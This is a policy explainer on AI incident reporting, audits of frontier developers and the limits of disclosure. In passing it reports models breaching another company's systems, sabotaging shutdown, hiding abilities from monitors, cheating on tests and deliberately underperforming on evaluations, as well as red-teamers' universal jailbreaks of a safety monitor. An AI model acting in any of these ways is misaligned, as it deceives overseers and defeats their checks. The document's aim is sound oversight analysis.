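A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Its sponsor, quoted by Merken and Scarcella, called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The requirement resembles near-miss reporting in aviation, where pilots and controllers report events that could have caused an accident but did not.

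A second federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, defines reportable events more broadly than SB 53. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the bill's triggers as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, and a loss of control. The definition excludes events during red teaming and other structured testing, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors cited as an example of the danger. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

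### Would regulators receive too many reports?

If the law covered every attempt by a model to get around a restriction, regulators could receive far more reports than they could read. METR found earlier in 2026 that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A developer that runs thousands of agents might see such behaviour every day, and officials could miss a report of a dangerous escape among hundreds of reports about models cheating on coding tests. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

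This is a good reason to sort incidents by seriousness, but a weak one for waiting until someone is injured. To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports of some incidents, and take longer to report those that need no emergency response. They also suggest that a company still trying to contain an incident could send a brief notice and provide the details later.

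California could, for instance, require companies to report promptly whenever one of their models gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and to report each quarter how many attempts their safeguards stopped. Companies would find the first rule easier to apply than one that depends on whether the model was deceptive. The first rule would have covered the breach at Hugging Face and the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, without requiring a report each time a model cheated on a test. The quarterly totals would let officials notice if a company that had stopped 40 attempts in one quarter stopped 400 in the next.

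Regulators also need people who can interpret the reports they receive. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. They want states to share more information with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security, and to warn other companies about software flaws that a model has exploited.

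### Has California amended SB 53?

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident appears to be unchanged. California's legislature ended its session on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI made its request. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows no action on the bill since it became law in September 2025, though the legislature could have amended the law through another bill. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights new laws on the independent verification of AI, children's safety and decisions about workers, but no change to incident reporting. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

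Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. However, the Department of Technology's annual review is required to consider only which models and developers the law covers, not whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow. The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to widen that definition, so unless Congress intervenes, any change is up to the state legislature.

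## How can outsiders check what a developer says?

Outsiders can compare a developer's documents with one another, test its public products, use special access to test its models, or audit the company itself. Audits can settle the most claims but need the most access. Illinois is the only American state to require audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### Why a published statement is weak evidence

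A developer's statement is good evidence only if the developer would probably not have published it if it were false. Suppose 95% of careful developers write "we found no serious risk", and 90% of careless ones write the same because they barely looked. A reader who thought a developer was 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate only to 51% after reading the sentence. Now suppose an independent auditor would approve the testing of 90% of careful developers but only 20% of careless ones. The auditor's approval would raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to 82%.

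California's ban on false statements makes lying riskier, but a company can mislead readers without lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that published results rarely give a test's exact conditions or show whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Safety staff can also make honest mistakes because they share their colleagues' assumptions or managers press them to approve a launch. If customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, careless developers can make the same claims at lower cost.

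### Comparing a developer's documents

Anyone can compare what a company has published and may find that a document came out late, that a promise has disappeared, or that two statements conflict.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used this method in February 2026 to accuse OpenAI of breaking California law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a violation could lead to fines.

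OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), explaining that it meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

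The documents settle part of this dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards however autonomous a model is. It also acknowledged that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a full report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on its reading of the framework and on the model's lack of autonomy.

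Outsiders could not check the second point, because OpenAI had neither a robust test nor a threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, including a public benchmark, and on experts' judgement. Other parts of the system card give some reason for doubt. OpenAI wrote that its hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. Neither observation proves that the model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards, since OpenAI had not defined how much was enough.

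The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not seem to have announced any action over the release since. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework, and it was preparing one in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had predicted this kind of enforcement in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and so relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

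### Testing the public product

Anyone who can buy a product can test claims about how it behaves. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of the company's own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a good result for one of a company's models is weak evidence about the others.

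One clear case of cheating would refute a claim that a model never cheats. A low rate of cheating is harder to establish, because the model may cheat more on tasks that Gray Swan did not include, or behave better when it recognises a test.

Testing a product also shows what it does more easily than why. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, gives the example of a flight-booking program that American Airlines offered to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The search results alone could not prove that the airline intended this, but its president confirmed it during a congressional investigation by defending the preference as the reason for building the system.

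When an AI model refuses a request, outsiders often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects product tests to become less informative over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to selected customers. As systems grow more complicated, a final answer will reveal less about how several models worked together to produce it. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests.

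Testers who try to break a product's safeguards may lose their accounts or face legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore recommends legal protections, known as safe harbours, for third-party evaluators.

### Testing with privileged access

Some developers let outsiders test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off, which helps to check claims about what the model can do. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute concluded that these results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models.

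Privileged access can also help outsiders test safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the same institute a version with its safety monitor switched on. After about ten hours of work, the testers had a universal jailbreak that needed only a single message. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to about 78% of the hacking requests in a set that OpenAI had supplied, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request.

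A failed attack on a safeguard proves much less than a successful one, which shows that the safeguard can fail. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and it solved none in one set of complex, multi-stage attacks. It might have solved some with better tools or more time. Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, so a low score is not always good evidence that a model lacks an ability.

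Irregular and Apollo tested a "near-final" version of the model, so their results may not apply exactly to the one OpenAI released. A separate group of red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the safety monitor, but they used it with earlier models. They found six complete universal jailbreaks. Testers may have no say in what a company does about the flaws they find, and OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch.

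The developer often decides what testers may examine, and when. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies usually grant access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can influence what the testers publish.

A developer could also cheat by giving testers a safer model than its customers get. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. To rule out such cheating, someone has to check the developer's records.

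### Auditing the company

Auditors test a company's models, examine its records and question its staff. A 2020 report with Miles Brundage as lead author proposed third-party audits. He has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes them. It has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

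*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes that auditors interview staff and see how a company trains its models, what it uses its computing power for and how it makes decisions. An auditor with this access could check whether the company tested the same version it released, whether a manager overruled the safety team, and whether staff began using a model before its safeguards were ready.

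An audit could have clarified the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Auditors could have read drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the disputed rule to find out whether the company had always meant it to depend on autonomy. They could also have asked what the Safety Advisory Group knew about the model's autonomy. But they could not have measured that autonomy reliably without a better test, and possibly no one, including OpenAI, had one.

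An audit is less trustworthy the more the auditor has to rely on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, which the paper recommends for the leading companies in the near term, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

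### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor that wants a client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that concealed large debts.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act made independent board members, rather than executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

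Brundage and his co-authors want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also recommend:

- disclosure of all financial ties between auditors and developers;
- standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor;
- a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction;
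- research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Customers and insurers could also demand audits. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has much more reason than the developer to want a strict auditor.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

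The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, payment cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract.

Auditors must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Their report has to cover:

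- whether the developer substantially complied with the law;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out its commitments;
- the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed;
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

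The law's main weakness is the standard that auditors apply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits will test whether companies comply with their own standards. If a company's framework promises to test once a year whether its models help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the test took place, but the company could pass even if one test a year is far too few.

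Levi and colleagues note that auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors have such standards, but these cover how to gather and document evidence, not what makes a good test of a model's hacking ability. In a letter opposing a California bill, four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards.

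It is also unclear whether officials will see full reports. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to unredacted copies, although the developer must keep them while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. If officials don't, the company being audited will largely control what the state learns from the audit.

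### Proposals for stricter audits

The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would go further than Illinois. So would a proposal that Anthropic published the same month. The California committee's analysis describes both:

| | Illinois law | House draft | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | An independent, competent third party | An organisation with a federal licence | An evaluator free of major conflicts of interest |
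| How often | Every year | Twice a year | Regularly |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Unredacted risk reports and system cards, the most capable models, and answers to questions |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Compliance, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Whether the company's risk report is rigorous and its conclusions are sound |
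| Who sees the results | The public and officials, with redactions | A federal centre, with combined findings for the public | The public, in a review by the evaluator |

Under the House draft, an auditor could object that one test a year is too few. The federal centre could refer problems to the US Attorney General and revoke the licences of bad auditors. But somebody would have to define what counts as "adequate", and ARI wants the federal government to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and wants independent auditors to check that developers meet them.

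Anthropic proposes letting evaluators publicly disagree with a developer's conclusions and redactions. They could not reveal confidential information but could publish almost anything else, including concerns about how the developer treated them. Anthropic also suggests that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators depend less on any one company. Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that fail audits. That power would give audits more force, but it would also give developers more reason to pressure auditors.

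California has moved more cautiously. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits, with results sent to the Attorney General, but the final law dropped this requirement. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that prepare for audits without requiring them. SB 813, which takes effect in January, sets up a voluntary system for independent verification organisations, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A June version, summarised by CalMatters, barred auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it.

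Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first step towards more compulsory audits. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

### Can California verify as well as trust?

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes how SB 53 is meant to work. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then verify the developers' claims about risks and safeguards. Singer and colleagues argue that this approach suits a fast-changing technology. In their view, strict rules could entrench the wrong policies, but waiting could expose people to serious harm, so the state should first collect better evidence.

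So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but no state agency routinely checks whether statements are true. ARI's criticism is therefore fair, even though the law gives officials more to work with than before.

Singer and colleagues also find that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. The state still has to decide how much detail to expect in safety frameworks. That choice affects verification, because an auditor can do little with a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. Singer and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could leave auditors much less time to check each new model.

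Few people could do this work, and developers want to hire them too. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The waiting periods that Brundage and his co-authors recommend would make auditors more independent but would make it harder to find enough qualified people by 2028.

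## When is there good reason not to disclose?

AI developers have good reason to withhold details that would help competitors copy their work, help criminals steal or misuse a model, or identify private individuals. These reasons usually justify redacting part of a document rather than withholding all of it. They are also weaker for disclosure to a regulator that can keep the details confidential than for disclosure to the public.

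### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If a company publishes its method for filtering training data, competitors can immediately copy it, and no court can make it secret again. A company might not pay to develop the method if it expected to have to publish it.

xAI has made this argument in court against AB 2013, California's training-data law. Since January 2026 the law has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since January 2022 and does not exempt small companies.

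Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued the attorney general over the law in the last days of December 2025. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that competitors who knew the sources and size of its datasets could work out what their own lacked. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. xAI said that publication would destroy its property and that California offers no compensation.

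On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that details about datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the company had not claimed, for example, that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive.

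Other companies' conduct also weakens xAI's claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted very general summaries instead of suing. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law requires it to give up anything valuable. xAI has also posted a limited summary that it says reveals no trade secrets, so its claim depends on the state demanding more. Its better argument is that the law is retroactive. Courts ask whether a company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information, and xAI began its work in 2023, before the bill was introduced.

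Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold the exact data mixture, the filtering code, or a useful source that competitors have overlooked. It is a poor reason to withhold whether the data includes copyrighted books, because competitors would learn almost nothing from a "yes". It is also a poor reason to withhold safety test results. In its motion, xAI complains that AB 2013 does not make developers alert the public to dangers, but publishing those results would alert the public.

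### Is a required disclosure compelled speech?

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. How much California must do to justify the law depends on which test the courts apply. Two of the tests take their names from Supreme Court cases of the 1980s.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
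| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The law is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome |

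xAI wants strict scrutiny. It relies on a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that test to a state law on social media companies' reports about content moderation. xAI also suspects California of trying to influence what its models say, since a legislative analysis of the bill mentioned biased data. It adds that the law would fail even an easier test, because consumers care how a model performs and can do little with a description of its data.

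California treats the summaries as facts about a product that help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech group's brief in the case, supports a relaxed test for laws that spread accurate information about commercial products. AI researchers also backed the state, and MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and "benchmark contamination", where a model has already seen the questions on a test.

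Bernal applied the middle test. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gave the example of a consumer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on medical data. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such information. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since further evidence might show that the summaries help consumers little or that the law requires more than is necessary.

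xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its complaint that Bernal acknowledged "consumer curiosity" was not a sufficient reason for the law, then upheld it on speculation that the state might find a better one. California replied that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

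The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for California because AB 2013 does not limit the summary to the 12 topics. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, so it probably won't settle the constitutional questions.

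Sokhansanj warns that xAI's arguments, if successful, would also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many disclosure rules outside AI. The Ninth Circuit recently considered similar rules on climate disclosure. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it ruled on 9 November that California can make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the judges treated AI similarly, a rule on dataset size might survive more easily than SB 53's requirement to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve forecasts and judgement.

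### Security and misuse

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Developers should therefore not disclose which employees have access to the weights, how their internal networks connect, or which security flaws they have not yet fixed.

An AI developer can disclose a good deal about its security without giving attackers much help. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Most security measures should meet the same standard. xAI disclosed in a public court filing that it limits access to information about its datasets by role and time, runs security tests and has an alert system. A thief would gain little from knowing this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation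 RAND, defines five security levels by how capable an attacker each should stop. A developer could publish the level that an auditor had confirmed without describing any of its defences.

Developers have good reason to withhold information that helps people misuse a model. If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, publishing the prompt or the model's answer would give everyone the same help. But the company can safely disclose that testers found such a prompt, how long it took them and whether it has fixed the problem. If companies didn't disclose those facts, they could hide a merely embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous.

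Criminals can learn from a published safety score which model to try, and everyone else can learn which company needs better safeguards. Once a model is on sale, criminals can find this out by testing it, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from people who would not have run the tests themselves. Developers also have a good reason to withhold test questions, because later models might be trained on them and the test would stop working. They can still publish a few harmless examples and describe the rest.

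### Personal data

Training data, customers' conversations and incident reports can all contain information about private individuals. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, identified only by numbers, and reporters soon tracked down one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots much more than they told search engines, so a company should not publish users' conversations just to show how people use its model.

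Privacy rarely justifies withholding totals or general descriptions. A statistic such as "nine per cent of conversations were about health" identifies nobody if the group is large. Disclosure can also help to protect privacy. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their datasets include personal information, which gives people a reason to ask whether theirs is included.

Employees and volunteers in experiments also deserve privacy, though senior managers have a weaker claim to anonymity for their official decisions. New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted, allowed companies to redact published safety documents to protect employees' or customers' privacy, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses.

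### Antitrust limits on sharing between competitors

Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making agreements at customers' expense. If two AI companies tell each other their prices and launch dates, each may find it easier to charge more or delay an improvement. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model could look like an agreement to restrict supply, even if both companies want to prevent harm.

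AI developers that cooperate with each other risk being sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September complaint alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, explains that the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems. Small start-ups may find this uncertainty even harder to handle because they have less money for legal advice.

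In July 2026 senators proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), which would give developers a defence in court if they had collaborated in good faith solely to address certain AI security risks. One such risk is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Developers usually notice these attacks first. Current law lets companies share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI. In a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026), Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute praised the bill for pairing targeted protection with guardrails against misuse.

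AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Several lawyers doubt that companies need a broad exemption. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to remove companies' fear of liability, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special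 protection.

Antitrust law is mainly a reason not to exchange prices, launch dates and product plans privately with competitors. Companies can still share safety findings with a regulator, which can warn other companies without the companies talking to each other. Publishing a test result is also usually safe. But companies should be careful about announcing that they will slow down if competitors do. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using remarks on a public call with investors to invite its competitor to collude.

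### Bostrom on openness and racing

Disclosure could also make competitors race harder. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected greater openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, partly because useful technology would spread faster. In the long term, he worried that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities would keep the leading developers close together. A developer whose rivals are two weeks behind cannot spend six months on safety and still finish first.

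*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem mathematically. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

Suppose every team knows the leading team's advantage in capability, d, and thinks a competitor's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The leader then sets its safety level at only d, because the second team could beat a more cautious leader by taking fewer precautions. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%, and with a lead of 0.1, it is 90%. The paper finds that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

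The model is a good reason for secrecy about capabilities and research methods, but not about safety. This is because its teams cannot check each other's precautions, so they cannot make their own depend on what other teams do. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably beneficial in the short and long term, which is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' later case for checkable claims.

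Secrecy can also make a race worse if people overestimate their competitors. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful. A company that wrongly believes a competitor is about to automate AI research might likewise abandon precautions it would otherwise keep.

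### Open weights, from GPT-2 to the present

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time, in stages because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released only a small version in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The lack of misuse does not settle whether they were right, because it could mean that the model was harmless or that the delay gave people time to prepare. But the episode showed that withholding a model may gain a developer little time. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

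Supporters of open weights point out that researchers can examine and modify a model without asking its developer, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and no single firm can withdraw it. Opponents reply that the developer cannot withdraw it either once people have downloaded the weights. Those people can train away the safeguards, and nobody monitors how they use the model.

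The two sides disagree partly about what to compare a model's risks with. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the same explanation is in every library. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not yet restrict the weights, because the evidence did not justify restrictions. OpenAI tested for this kind of added risk before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for "High" capability.

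That method seems right, but its result applies only to those models. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could have the version without safeguards, which broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The case for openness gets weaker the more a model's most dangerous version adds to what people can already do.

Releasing weights doesn't make a developer transparent. DeepSeek, for example, scored 32 on Stanford's 2025 index, and Alibaba scored 26. Wan and colleagues find two groups among the five companies scored on open models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. All five averaged 50, compared with about 35 for the other eight companies, but the open developers' average drops to 39 without IBM.

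A developer's reasons for secrecy depend partly on whether it releases its model's weights. A developer that releases them has already given up most of its control over misuse, so preventing misuse is a weak reason to hide how it tested the model. It may still want to hide its training data from competitors or from authors who might sue.

### Different information for different audiences

Many conflicts between secrecy and disclosure are easier to resolve when a developer can disclose more to some audiences than to others. It can publish its main findings, show more to vetted researchers who agree to protect the material, and give a regulator enough to check the rest. Vetting should assess whether researchers can handle the material safely, not whether they are friendly to the company.

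Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model could help amateurs plan how to produce a dangerous virus. It recruits 60 people without laboratory training. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and half use only the web. Experts judge 12 of the 30 plans made with the model to be workable, compared with 3 of the other 30. The result exceeds a limit the developer set in advance, so the developer adds safeguards before release.

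| Information | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and decision | 12 of 30 against 3 of 30, the limit, and what the company did | Also each plan's score, without names | Also minutes of the decision and any dissent |
| Method | Number of participants, time allowed, who graded the plans, whether safeguards were on | Also the tasks and grading rules | Everything, with the right to repeat the test |
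| The plans and the model's answers | Nothing | Selected extracts in a secure room, if their work requires it | Inspection on site by cleared experts |
| Ways around the new safeguards | How many testers found and how many remain | Details, if they are helping to fix them | Details of serious ones that remain |
| Participants' identities | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless there is a complaint about their treatment |

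The published figures would not help anyone make a virus. They would show readers that the model made a large difference, and that the evidence comes from only 60 people. If the company published only "we found elevated risk and responded appropriately", readers would learn neither. The company might reasonably delay publication until the new safeguards work, but it should tell the regulator immediately, because the model could be stolen or misused inside the company before release.

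Even the regulator doesn't need its own copy of the plans. A government office that stored plans from several companies would become an attractive target for theft. The regulator's experts could instead read the plans at the developer's premises and take away only their own conclusions.

Under SB 53, the developer makes the first decision about what to withhold. It may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least learn that something is missing. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. But no official routinely compares the two versions, so a company could remove an embarrassing result, call it a trade secret and expect nobody to notice.

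The EU relies more on officials to keep information confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code, and to secure it against theft. They may request only what is strictly necessary to do their job. Article 53 applies the same duty of confidentiality to the technical documentation that developers give the AI Office. A trade secret is therefore not a reason for a company to withhold a document from officials. The public, however, has to trust officials to use the information they receive.

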